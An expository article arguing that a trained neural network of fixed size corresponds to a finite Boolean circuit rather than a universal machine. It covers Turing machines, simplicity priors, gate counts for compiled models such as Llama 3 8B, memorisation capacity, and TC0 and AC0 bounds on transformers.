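# Fixed-Size Neural Networks as Bounded Circuits Rather Than Universal Machines

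## The claim, and the terms it is stated in

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or an encoded stretch of text, and passes it through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear step. Training usually starts from random parameters and changes them little by little until the outputs fit a set of examples. Many parameter settings would fit the same examples but give different outputs on other inputs, so predicting how a trained network will behave on new inputs requires an account of which settings training tends to reach.

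One such account, from algorithmic information theory, treats learning as a search through computer programs that favours short programs over long ones. The theory measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Reasoning in this account starts from a prior over all programs, which is a probability distribution over them before any data comes in. Training a neural network only picks parameters for a computation of fixed structure, size and running time, so this reasoning may not carry over.

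The objection came up in the debate around *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* by Belrose and Pope (2024), an essay against one argument for expecting future AIs to deceive their developers. In the objection, "running time" means the time of one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output. A language model produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) per pass, so a long answer takes many passes. The simple form of the objection concerns only a single pass.

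### Programs and Turing machines

A program is a finite list of instructions. For example, a program can compute parity, which is 1 if a string of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The parity of 10110 is 1, and the parity of 1001 is 0. Three instructions are enough: start with the answer 0; go through the bits one at a time and flip the answer at every 1; when no bits remain, output the answer. The same instructions work for five bits or five billion because the second is a loop.

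The standard way to make "program" precise comes from Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape of squares, each of which holds one symbol or stays blank. At every step the machine looks at one square. Its current state and the symbol on that square together determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. For parity, two working states and six rules are enough:

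| State | On reading 0 | On reading 1 | On reading a blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | move right, stay in Even | move right, go to Odd | write 0 and halt |
| Odd | move right, stay in Odd | move right, go to Even | write 1 and halt |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, the definition makes two idealisations. The tape is infinite, and a function counts as computable however long the machine takes to compute it. Without them, a function could fail to be computable merely because time or memory ran out. Computing parity hardly relies on either idealisation, since the machine above reads each bit once and never goes back. But checking whether a string reads the same backwards takes memory that grows with the string.

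A universal machine is a Turing machine that can run any other Turing machine. Turing wrote the rule table as a string of symbols, so that a machine can read it from its tape like any other input. One example in his 1936 paper is a machine that prints 010101... forever. Its first rule (in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right and go to state 2) becomes the string DADDCRDAA, and replacing letters with digits turns the whole four-rule table into one 47-digit number. The universal machine looks up the rule that applies, carries it out, records the new configuration and repeats. With a suitable coding of the six parity rules and the string 10110 on its tape, it would output 1. An ordinary computer similarly runs whatever software its owner installs, but its memory is finite.

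The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal machine. Description length is a more general term for the number of bits needed to specify something in a given language, whether that language consists of programs, circuits or network weights. This number depends a good deal on the language. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with the text of *Hamlet*, which can be given as the full text, a compressed file, a one-line download command, or the words "Text of Hamlet" for a reader who has memorised the play. Each description is shorter than the one before and relies on more that the reader already has.

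### Circuits and circuit families

*Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) defines a Boolean circuit as a diagram of AND, OR and NOT gates in which connections run from the inputs towards the outputs and never form a cycle. Unlike a Turing machine, a circuit has no tape. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, though textbooks differ slightly on what they count. The parity of two bits takes four gates. An OR gate checks that at least one bit is 1, an AND gate followed by a NOT gate checks that they are not both 1, and a final AND gate combines the two results.

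Longer strings need more copies of this block. *Boolean Circuits*, a set of University of Waterloo course notes, gives a construction that takes the parity of each pair of bits, then pairs up the results and repeats until one bit is left. Eight bits need seven blocks in three rounds. The number of gates grows in proportion to the number of bits, while the depth grows only with the logarithm of that number.

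| Bits in the input | Rules in the Turing machine | Steps the machine takes | Gates in the circuit | Depth of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 9 | 28 | 9 |
| 32 | 6 | 33 | 124 | 15 |
| 1,024 | 6 | 1,025 | 4,092 | 30 |

The second column is the same in every row because one machine covers them all, but each row needs its own circuit. The eight-bit circuit has no input for a ninth bit. It can handle a shorter string if the user fills the spare inputs with zeros, which leave parity unchanged. Course notes from Georgia Tech give a similar example, a 32-bit adder, which correctly adds numbers of fewer than 32 bits but cannot add numbers longer than 32 bits.

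To compare circuits with programs, theorists therefore use a circuit family, an infinite list with one circuit for each input length. A family of parity circuits computes parity on every string. The definition does not require a way to produce the circuits, so a family of small circuits can compute a function that no Turing machine can. Arora and Barak give an example in which all Turing machines are numbered. The correct answer for a string of *n* ones is 1 if machine number *n* outputs 1 on that string, and 0 otherwise. The answer for every other string is 0. No program computes this function for all *n*. But for any particular *n*, the answer for the string of all ones is a single fixed bit, so a small circuit can output that bit when its input is all ones and 0 otherwise.

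Requiring a circuit family to be uniform closes this loophole. A family is uniform if one short program that uses few computing resources can generate all of its circuits. The parity family is uniform because the rule "wire up *n* − 1 copies of the two-bit block as a tournament" outlines such a program. The family in the example is not uniform, because a program that generated it would also solve the unsolvable problem. Arora and Barak's version limits the generating program to memory that grows with the logarithm of the input length. Under that condition, uniform families of polynomial size solve exactly the problems that an ordinary Turing machine solves in polynomial time.

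In these terms, a finished network with a fixed number of inputs corresponds to one circuit. Theorems about families describe how size and depth must grow as inputs get longer, so applying them to a single network requires care. Uniformity in particular does not constrain a single circuit, because some short program can always print a finite object of modest size.

### Priors that favour short descriptions

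A length-based prior gives each hypothesis a probability that falls exponentially with its description length. In the simplest version, each extra bit halves the probability, so a 20-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit one. Choosing each bit with a fair coin flip produces the same pattern, so the chance of getting a particular 20-bit program is 2<sup>−20</sup>, or about one in a million.

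Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed to set prior probabilities by the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine output a given sequence. In the notation of Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, the resulting universal prior is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \to x} 2^{-|p|}$$

where *x* is a string of bits, |*p*| is the length of program *p*, and the sum runs over the programs that make the machine print something beginning with *x*. It equals the probability that a universal machine fed with coin flips would print such an output. Solomonoff induction uses it to predict. Suppose the data so far is a long run of 010101... A very short program prints that pattern and goes on printing it, while programs that print the same run and then break off into something else mostly need extra bits to say where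 and how. Most of the weight therefore sits on the pattern continuing.

Running time does not appear in the formula. Two programs of equal length that print *x* contribute equally, even if one finishes in a second and the other takes longer than the age of the universe. Ebtekar and colleagues, who defend the universal prior as an ideal of learning, deliberately ignore time and memory because they want a standard for what a learner with unlimited computation could do. One consequence is that no program can compute *M*.

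Versions that do charge for time exist. Filan and colleagues study a speed prior in which each program's contribution is divided by the number of steps *t*(*p*, *x*) that it takes to print *x*:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

Doubling the running time now lowers a program's prior probability as much as adding one bit to its length. They prove that all the strings which no program can print within *t* steps share a total probability of at most 1/*t*. Penalizing time brings the prior closer to a real computer, though it is still some way from a neural network. A speed prior lets a sufficiently short program run for any length of time, whereas a forward pass of fixed structure has a fixed limit on its computation. The forward pass also gains nothing by finishing early, since the network performs the same layers of arithmetic on easy and hard inputs. The stronger form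 of the objection therefore also applies to speed priors and to priors over circuits of varying size.

### Three limits and two questions

"Fixed size" covers three limits that arguments about neural networks often fail to distinguish. A finite number of parameters limits how many numbers training can adjust to store what the network learns. Finite precision restricts each weight and intermediate value to a finite set of possibilities, 65,536 for a 16-bit number, which limits the information that can pass from one layer to the next. Fixed depth limits how many operations the network can perform in sequence within a pass, whatever the input.

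The limits on parameters, precision and time have different effects. A finite number of parameters cannot by itself separate a network from a universal machine, because a universal machine also has a finite rule table, along with unlimited tape and time. If a network could store numbers with unlimited precision, the digits of a single number could replace the tape. If it could apply its layers any number of times, the time limit would also disappear. So a proof that some neural network matches a Turing machine may depend on lifting just one or two of these limits, and a reader has to check which.

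The number of parameters and their precision also limit how many functions a network can compute. A network with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each has at most 2<sup>16,000</sup> different settings. There are 2<sup>16,384</sup> functions that assign a 0 or a 1 to every 14-bit string, so the network cannot compute most of them, however it is trained.

This bound limits what a network can compute. The objection to program priors also involves which of those computable functions training prefers. The bound need not affect that preference, as eight-bit parity shows. The University of Waterloo notes prove that every function from *n* bits to one bit has a circuit of at most 2<sup>n</sup> + 1 gates, if gates may take any number of inputs. For eight bits that is 257 gates, so a network of quite modest size could compute any such function. Suppose training shows the network the correct parity for 200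 of the 256 possible strings. By the counting argument that Ebtekar and colleagues set out, 2<sup>56</sup> functions (about 72 quadrillion), including parity, agree with all 200 answers. For any string that training left out, exactly half of these functions output 1 and half output 0. The size limit excludes none of them, so if the trained network gets the other 56 strings right, something about training must have favoured parity.

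Ebtekar and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss universal approximation theorems, which show that neural networks can approximate arbitrary functions. Histograms have an equivalent property, and the ability to fit anything gives no reason to expect good predictions on new data. The theorems therefore don't explain why networks work well in practice, although people often cite them as the explanation.

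Capacity matters to the second question in one direction. If no setting of the parameters computes a function, training cannot produce it, however short its program. Training might still favor functions with short programs among those that remain. It could behave like the universal prior with every program too large or too slow for the network removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. The facts about structure, size and running time neither rule this out nor give any reason to believe it.

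Critics of program priors can also accept that training prefers simple functions in some sense. In a comment on the essay, Belrose denied meaning Solomonoff's prior by simplicity, and said that the sense in which networks lean towards "simple" functions is still being researched. Ebtekar and colleagues see signs that modern models roughly approximate universal induction, but they too leave open whether the bias they find in networks extends to all short programs.

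## How a trained network compiles into a finite Boolean circuit

After training, a network's weights no longer change, and a forward pass is a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and a few other operations on numbers with a set number of bits. A small circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can carry out each operation. Connecting these circuits gives one large circuit that computes the same function as the network.

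The start-up Taalas has built something close to such a circuit, a chip called the HC1 with the weights of the language model Llama 3.1 8B fixed in its silicon. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, the chip has around 53 billion transistors. That is fewer than seven per weight, too few to give every weight its own multiplier, so the chip presumably reuses the same arithmetic circuits many times for each token. A Boolean circuit can't reuse gates this way because it has no loops, so it needs separate gates for every operation.

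### Numbers, sums and products

An eight-bit integer occupies eight wires. Adding two bits gives a sum bit and a carry bit. The sum bit is the parity of the two input bits, so the four-gate parity block computes it. The AND gate in that block that checks whether both inputs are 1 also outputs the carry. In longer additions, every column after the first must also add the carry from the column before. Two parity blocks and an OR gate, nine gates in total, can add these three bits. Engineers call this unit a full adder. An eight-bit adder needs seven full adders and one parity block for the first column, which makes 67 gates.

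The circuit multiplies by long multiplication, as taught in school. In binary, 5 × 3 is 101 × 11. Multiplying 101 by each digit of 11 gives 101 and 1010, and their sum is 1111, or 15. Each product of two binary digits takes one AND gate, since it is 1 only when both digits are 1. Multiplying two eight-bit numbers takes 64 of these products, and a standard design sums them with 48 full adders and eight parity blocks, for a total of 528 gates.

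Design software can reduce this gate count. *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference* (2026), which proposes cheaper arithmetic for language models, reports 391 gates for an eight-bit multiplier, using a library with more kinds of gate. The adder that keeps a 16-bit running total brings the full multiply-add to 487 gates. A four-bit multiply-add takes 119. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (van Baalen, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2023) allows 27 bits for the running total, so that 4,096 products of the largest possible size cannot overflow it. That would take eleven more full adders, bringing the eight-bit count to nearly 600 gates.

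Networks often compute with floating-point numbers, which have a sign, an exponent *e* and a fraction *m*, and represent ±(1 + *m*) × 2<sup>*e*</sup>. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. To multiply two of these numbers, a circuit combines the signs, adds the exponents, multiplies the (1 + *m*) factors and rounds the result. Addition is more awkward, because the circuit must first shift one of the factors until the exponents match, then shift the result afterwards.

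Published gate counts for this arithmetic vary. Luo and Sun (2024), in *Addition is All You Need for Energy-efficient Language Models*, estimate 584 gates for one multiplication in a 16-bit format with ten fraction bits. That looks too low. They allow 18 full adders for summing 121 digit products, but a full adder turns three bits into two, so reducing 121 bits to the product's 22 takes about 99 of them. The formulas in *Towards Cheaper Inference in Deep Networks with Lower Bit-Width Accumulators* (2024) account for this reduction and also include the addition that follows the multiplication. With bfloat16 inputs and a 32-bit running total, they give roughly 2,000 gates per multiply-add.

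Because of rounding, a floating-point sum can depend on the order of the additions, as van Baalen and colleagues point out. The same weights can therefore give slightly different outputs on different hardware. The weights determine a circuit only together with a number format, a rounding rule and an order of operations.

A trained network's weights are fixed, so most of its multiplications have one constant factor and can be done with a smaller circuit. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) gives the example of the weight 0.375, which equals 1/4 + 1/8. Multiplying by it takes two shifts and one addition, and the shifts need no gates because they only change where wires connect. For four-bit floating-point weights, *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) puts the saving at about a factor of six per multiplier.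 The resulting circuit doesn't store the weights as numbers, because they are built into its gates and wiring.

### From one neuron to a whole pass

After summing its products, a neuron applies a nonlinear activation function. The simplest common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, which can be done with a NOT gate on the sign bit and one AND gate for each remaining bit. Smoother activation functions involve exponentials, but a circuit can instead use a table that lists the output for every possible input. By the University of Waterloo bound of 2<sup>n</sup> + 1 gates for each output bit, an eight-bit table takes at most 2,056 gates and a 16-bit table about a million. At 16 bits, a designer would normally approximate the curve with a few short polynomials, which need only additions and multiplications.

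Most current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward step, which processes each token separately. Attention multiplies numbers computed from one token by numbers computed from another. Both factors depend on the input, so these products need general multipliers. Softmax then turns the resulting scores into positive shares that add up to one by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The exponentials can come from a table or a polynomial. The circuit divides by long division, a series of comparisons and subtractions whose length is fixed because the numbers have a fixed length. It contains a separate copy of the comparison and subtraction for each round, which is called unrolling.

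The output wires of one layer become the input wires of the next. A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so the circuit contains a copy of each layer for every position in the context window, the largest number of tokens one pass can read. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) treats a trained transformer with a window of *N* tokens and fixed precision as a fixed function from *N* tokens to a probability distribution over the next one. Padding fills the window when the input is shorter. The circuit can choose the most probable token using only comparisons, or sample a token at random by taking random bits as extra inputs.

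### How many gates one pass takes

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference* counts 6.98 billion multiplications by a weight for each token, excluding the final step, which scores the vocabulary. Attention adds 2*dc* multiply-adds per token in each layer, where *d* is the number of values that represent a token (4,096 in this model) and *c* is the number of tokens it attends to. Over a full window of 8,192 tokens, *c* averages about 4,096, so attention adds 1.07 billion multiply-adds per token across all layers.

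Liu and colleagues calculate the size of a circuit that hardwires a larger and more recent model, gpt-oss 120B, which OpenAI released in 2025 with four-bit weights. At a little over 200 transistors per multiply-add, the circuit would cover 176,000 square millimetres of silicon, with 138 million transistors per square millimetre. That is about 24 trillion transistors, or 6 trillion gates at four transistors per gate. The model uses only some of its weights for any one token, but the circuit has to contain them all because different tokens use different weights.

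| Circuit | Multiply-adds | Gates for each | Total gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, one token, 4-bit integers | 7.0 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 119 | 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Llama 3 8B, one token, 8-bit integers | 7.0 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 487 | 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Llama 3 8B, one token, bfloat16 | 7.0 × 10<sup>9</sup> | about 2,000 | 1.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
| gpt-oss 120B, one token, hardwired 4-bit weights | 1.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> | about 50 | 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
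| Llama 3 8B, full window of 8,192 tokens, 8-bit integers | 6.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 487 | 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> |

The first four rows cover only the multiplications by weights for a single token, with the results for earlier tokens already stored in memory. Only the last row describes a circuit that takes in the whole text and outputs the next token. Activation functions and softmax add comparatively little, because a layer has thousands of multiply-adds for every activation.

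All these totals are upper limits on the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. The final design by Liu and colleagues takes less than a tenth of the area they first estimated. One reason is that four-bit weights have only 16 possible values, so a neuron can add up all the inputs that share a weight and then multiply the sum once.

### How many functions the weights can specify

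The bound given earlier for 1,000 parameters has a general form. *W* parameters of *p* bits each have at most 2<sup>*pW*</sup> settings, so, with the structure and the arithmetic fixed,

$$\text{number of functions the network can compute} \le 2^{pW}$$

For 8 billion parameters at 16 bits, *pW* is 1.28 × 10<sup>11</sup>. Specifying an arbitrary function from *n* bits to one bit takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> bits, one for each possible input. At *n* = 37 that is about 1.37 × 10<sup>11</sup> bits, slightly more than the weights contain. Across all settings of its weights, the network can therefore compute at most one in 2<sup>9.4 billion</sup> of the yes-or-no functions of 37 bits.

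Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token takes 17 bits to encode. Thirty-seven bits is therefore only just over two tokens of input, while a full window of 8,192 tokens is 139,264 bits.

The bound counts some functions more than once. For example, swapping two feedforward neurons along with their weights doesn't change the function, at least in exact arithmetic. Llama 3 8B has 14,336 of these neurons in every layer, but all the ways of reordering them account for less than 6 million of the 128 billion bits.

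### How many of those bits a network uses

Memorisation experiments also give a limit on how much a network can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on random sequences, which have no pattern to learn, so a model could predict its training data better than chance only by storing some of it. They calculated the number of bits stored from how much the trained model could compress the data. As the dataset grew, this number rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

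A network can remember different random datasets only if training on them produces different functions. So if a network can store *C* bits, training must be able to produce roughly 2<sup>*C*</sup> functions. For these models, the exponent per parameter is therefore between 3.5 and the full 16 bits. If the same storage rate held, 8 billion parameters would store about 29 billion bits. That is a long extrapolation, since the largest model measured on random data at both precisions had 6.9 million parameters.

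Other experiments gave lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) also reports 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a finished model. This may be an underestimate, because the largest dataset gave the highest reading. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and found only about 0.8. The rate evidently depends on the task, the architecture and the length of training, so 3.6 is not a universal value, but all of these figures are well below 16.

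Quantisation, which means rounding a network's numbers to fewer bits, tests something different: how much of the precision matters for the network's behaviour. *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference* includes such a test on Llama 3 8B, with average accuracy over nine benchmarks:

| Weights | Intermediate values | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
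| 16 bits | 16 bits | 68.2% |
| 8 bits | 8 bits | 68.2% |
| 4 bits | 8 bits | 67.5% |
| 4 bits | 4 bits | 65.2% |

Four-bit weights reduce the bound for 8 billion parameters from 2<sup>128 billion</sup> to 2<sup>32 billion</sup>, while accuracy drops by less than a percentage point. Networks can use even fewer bits per weight if training takes the limit into account. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) cites language models whose weights take only the values −1, 0 and 1, which requires less than 1.6 bits per weight.

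Rounding can leave a network's average benchmark accuracy unchanged and still change its outputs on many inputs. In the same tests, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 61.9% at full precision on LAMBADA, a benchmark that asks for the last word of a passage, but close to zero in every quantised version. The low-order bits of a weight help determine the exact function the network computes, though for most models they seem to contribute little to the skills that benchmarks measure.

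### Why a single network belongs to every circuit class

Theorists sort problems into complexity classes by how the circuits for them must grow as the input gets longer. The class AC0, for example, contains the problems that circuit families can solve with constant depth and a number of gates at most polynomial in the input length, using AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs. Saying that a particular language model belongs to such a class gives no information about the model.

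A circuit can store any function from a fixed number of bits to one bit as a lookup table, with a separate AND gate to recognise each input whose output is 1 and an OR gate to join them. With NOT gates at the bottom, its depth is three. If the circuits for all other input lengths output 0, they form a family with this one, and no circuit in the family is deeper than three or larger than the table. Since a constant bounds both depth and size, the family is in AC0 for any choice of function, and therefore in all the usual larger classes. A network with several output bits needs one table for each bit.

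Eight-bit parity is trivially in AC0 because a fixed-size circuit can compute it, but the limits of fixed depth keep parity on inputs of arbitrary length out of the class. Class membership is a substantive claim only when input length is unbounded. A theorem that places transformers in a complexity class is therefore about a series of models with ever longer context windows, and perhaps growing precision, rather than a single deployed model.

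For a single model, the useful facts are the size and depth of its circuit. A lookup table for Llama 3 8B would need up to 2<sup>139,264</sup> gates for every output bit, a number with almost 42,000 digits. The compiled circuit needs about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Both circuits compute the same function and have constant size in the asymptotic sense, but only the compiled one is small enough to describe a computation that a real computer could run.

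### Networks that run in a loop

A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time. It keeps a list of numbers called its state, and at every step the same weights compute a new state from the old one and the next symbol. It can take inputs of any length, so no single circuit can compute its output for all of them.

With finite precision, a recurrent network is still a very limited machine. A state of *d* numbers with *p* bits each has at most 2<sup>*pd*</sup> possible values, and the current state and symbol determine the next state. The network is therefore a finite automaton, a machine with a finite set of states, a rule for moving between them and no tape. The two-state parity machine is in effect one too, so a recurrent network with one bit of state can compute parity on strings of any length.

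The network cannot do the same for palindromes, strings that read the same backwards. Suppose its state has 1,000 numbers of 16 bits, which allows 2<sup>16,000</sup> values. There are twice as many strings of 16,001 bits, so at least two different strings, *u* and *v*, must leave the network in the same state. If it then reads the reverse of *u*, the whole input is a palindrome when it began with *u* but not when it began with *v*. Because the state was the same in both cases, the network gives the same answer to both, and one answer is wrong. Adding units or bits only moves the failure to longer strings, but numbers of unlimited precision would remove it.

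Unrolling a recurrent network over an input of *n* symbols gives a chain of *n* copies of its update circuit, which computes the same result. The network therefore defines a uniform circuit family whose size grows in proportion to *n*, so it is meaningful to ask which complexity class it belongs to.

*Descriptive complexity for neural networks via Boolean networks* (Ahvonen, Heiman and Kuusisto, 2023) proves a general version of this correspondence that accounts for size. A Boolean network is a set of true-or-false variables that all update at once in each round, each by its own rule. For example, suppose X takes Y's old value and Y takes the opposite of X's old value. Starting from X = 1 and Y = 0, the pair goes through 10, 00, 01 and 11, then returns to 10. The logic used in the paper also allows auxiliary variables with preset starting values.

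They show that every floating-point network, with or without loops, translates into such a program and back. The network and the program produce essentially the same sequence of states, apart from a fixed delay per step. For a fixed number format and fixed kinds of activation function, a network with *N* neurons and *L* connections becomes a program of size proportional to *N* + *L*. The delay grows with the logarithm of the largest number of connections at any neuron, because the program can add the products in pairs, as in the parity tournament. In the other direction, a program of size *s* becomes a network with a number of neurons proportional to *s*. These programs also translate into circuits that feed their output back in as input, again with size growing only proportionally.

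Ahvonen and colleagues note that a single Boolean function trivially models any network with finitely many inputs if its size doesn't matter. Their theorems limit how large the circuit needs to be, but a "proportional" bound can still include a large constant, roughly the hundreds or thousands of gates in a multiply-add. The general bound is also looser than practice. With binary numbers, it grows with the fourth power of the number of bits, while the multipliers in real chips grow roughly with the square.

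They prove that a floating-point network whose neurons apply no activation function can imitate any other floating-point network, using at most polynomially many more neurons. This is possible because floating-point rounding is itself nonlinear. The result would be false for networks that compute exactly with real numbers, because without a nonlinear activation function their layers collapse into a single linear map, which cannot even compute the parity of two bits.

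## What fixed depth allows and rules out in one pass

A longer text gives a transformer more token positions and longer attention sums, but no more layers. The network therefore defines a family of circuits that get wider as the input grows. If the circuits use two-input gates, they also get deeper, because adding *n* numbers in pairs takes about log *n* rounds. Their depth stays constant if they use threshold gates, which take any number of inputs, and this constant depth limits what the family can compute however wide its circuits become.

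### Threshold gates

A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least *k* of its inputs are 1, where *k* is a fixed number. Another version outputs 1 if at most *k* of them are. In the "at least" version, the gate is an OR gate when *k* is 1 and an AND gate when *k* is the number of inputs. TC0 is the class of problems that families of threshold-gate circuits with constant depth and polynomial size can solve.

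These gates can compute parity with a small circuit of constant depth. The parity of eight bits is 1 when the number of ones is 1, 3, 5 or 7. For each of these values, one gate checks that the count is at least that high, another checks that it is at most that high, and an AND gate combines the two. An OR gate over the four results gives the parity. The whole circuit has 13 gates and a depth of 3. For 1,024 bits the same design takes 1,537 gates, still at depth 3, while the tournament of two-bit blocks took 4,092 gates and a depth of 30. Furst, Saxe and Sipser, and independently Ajtai, proved in the early 1980s that no polynomial-size, constant-depth family of circuits with only AND, OR and NOT gates computes parity. AC0 is therefore strictly smaller than TC0.

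Adding many numbers works the same way. If an input bit stands for 4, the circuit connects it to each gate four times. The gates compare the total with every possible value, and OR gates output the binary digits of the value that matches. The total of *n* whole numbers of about log *n* bits each can take only polynomially many values, so the circuit stays polynomial in size.

### From layers to constant depth

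Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if the values at each token position fit into *c* log *n* bits, where *n* is the input length in tokens and *c* is a constant. One token needs about log *n* bits to point to another. For example, numbering 8,192 positions takes 13 bits. This is far too few bits to copy the whole text into one position.

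The proof builds the circuit layer by layer, starting from a lemma about lookup tables. A function of *c* log *n* bits has only *n*<sup>*c*</sup> possible inputs, so a table for it has polynomial size and a depth of 3. Tables can therefore handle every step that involves just one or two tokens. In attention, a table computes the score between each pair of tokens, for all pairs at once. Threshold gates add up the scores for each token, at some constant depth *d*<sub>⊕</sub>. More tables divide each score by this total and multiply the result by the other token's values. A second sum combines the weighted terms, and a last table carries out the feedforward step. Each layer thus contains three rounds of tables and two sums. One further table at the bottom converts tokens and positions into numbers, so a transformer with *d* layers becomes a circuit of

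$$\text{depth} = 3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d$$

With 32 layers that is 291 + 64*d*<sub>⊕</sub>, whether the input has 100 tokens or 100 million.

The theorem is informative about how depth grows, but its polynomial size bound is nearly useless for estimating how large a circuit one model needs. Llama 3 8B represents each token by 4,096 values of 16 bits, or 65,536 bits in total. At 8,192 tokens, that makes *c* about 5,000, and a single lookup table in the proof would have up to 2<sup>65,536</sup> rows. The circuit compiled from ordinary arithmetic, by contrast, has about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> gates.

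Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that these circuits form a uniform family, so the bound can be compared with classes of problems that algorithms solve. Earlier bounds on transformers often used non-uniform TC0.

Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to the transformer's design. Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer processes all positions in a layer at once, which makes training on long texts fast. Constant-depth circuits are an idealised form of the same parallelism. They therefore suggest a "parallelism tradeoff", an idea they call speculative, in which any architecture as parallel as the transformer has similar limits. They also mention that the restriction might help learning by narrowing the range of functions a network can represent, though they have no evidence for this.

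The same paper also constructs transformers that, within this limit, read a description of a threshold circuit together with an input and evaluate the circuit on that input. This resembles a universal machine running a program from its tape, except that the circuit's depth is limited in advance. The paper left open whether ordinary transformers can solve every problem in uniform TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) that transformers with an idealised form of attention can do so if the input also contains enough blank tokens.

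### Adding more bits

The lookup tables become larger than polynomial when precision grows faster than log *n*. A table for *n*-bit numbers, for example, has 2<sup>*n*</sup> rows. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, replaced the tables with arithmetic and showed that softmax transformers stay in TC0 even if every number has polynomially many bits, such as *n*<sup>2</sup>, which is about 67 million bits per number at 8,192 tokens.

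The proof relies on a 2002 result by Hesse and colleagues that threshold circuits of constant depth can multiply *n* numbers together. Division and the exponential function in softmax follow from this. To compute *e*<sup>5</sup>, for example, the circuit first takes out a power of two: *e*<sup>5</sup> ≈ 2<sup>7</sup> × *e*<sup>0.148</sup>. It then computes the second factor from a power series. The number of terms needed is proportional to the number of bits, but the circuit can compute all the terms at once and then add them.

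Sums of floating-point numbers take more care, because their exponents can differ so much that writing all the numbers out in full would take too many digits. Chiang groups numbers with nearby exponents into blocks, with wide gaps between the blocks, and adds each block exactly. The rounded result depends only on the largest block with a nonzero sum, except that the sign of the next such block can decide a tie.

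With polynomial precision and a fixed number of layers, a single pass therefore stays in TC0. Chiang also gives a version for exact real arithmetic. Suppose a softmax transformer answers yes when its output is above zero and no when it is below. If the output always differs from zero by at least 2<sup>−*q*(*n*)</sup> for some polynomial *q*, the problem it solves is in TC0. A fixed-depth construction that goes beyond TC0 must therefore produce some outputs closer to zero than any such bound allows.

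### Constant precision and the order of rounding

The number formats used in practice have a constant width. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024) proved a tighter bound for transformers with constant precision and a constant number of layers. In a single pass, such a transformer can compute only functions in AC0, so it can compute neither parity nor majority (whether more than half the bits are 1) on inputs of every length.

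This bound assumes that the hardware rounds after every addition. In bfloat16, a running total of ones stops at 256, because 257 lies halfway between two representable numbers and rounds back down. In general, adding a fixed amount and rounding never reverses the order of two totals, so repeatedly adding the same amount moves a total in one direction until it stops. Parity would need a total that keeps switching back and forth. A classical theorem on automata without such cycles implies that the whole sum is in AC0.

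In Chiang's paper and several earlier ones, the sum is instead exact and rounded only once, at the end. Rounding then preserves the sign of a long sum of +1s and −1s, which is enough to determine the majority, a function AC0 circuits cannot compute. Hardware usually falls between the two assumptions. A count of ones kept as a 32-bit floating-point total stops increasing only at 16,777,216, far beyond a window of 8,192 tokens. For ordinary inputs, TC0 is probably the more informative bound.

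### Problems outside the bound

Finding the final order of five cups after a series of rearrangements means composing permutations of five objects, a standard test of whether a network can track a changing state. Barrington proved in the 1980s that this problem is complete for NC1, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates can solve at a depth proportional to log *n*. Every problem in NC1 therefore reduces to it, so if TC0 contained it, TC0 would contain all of NC1.

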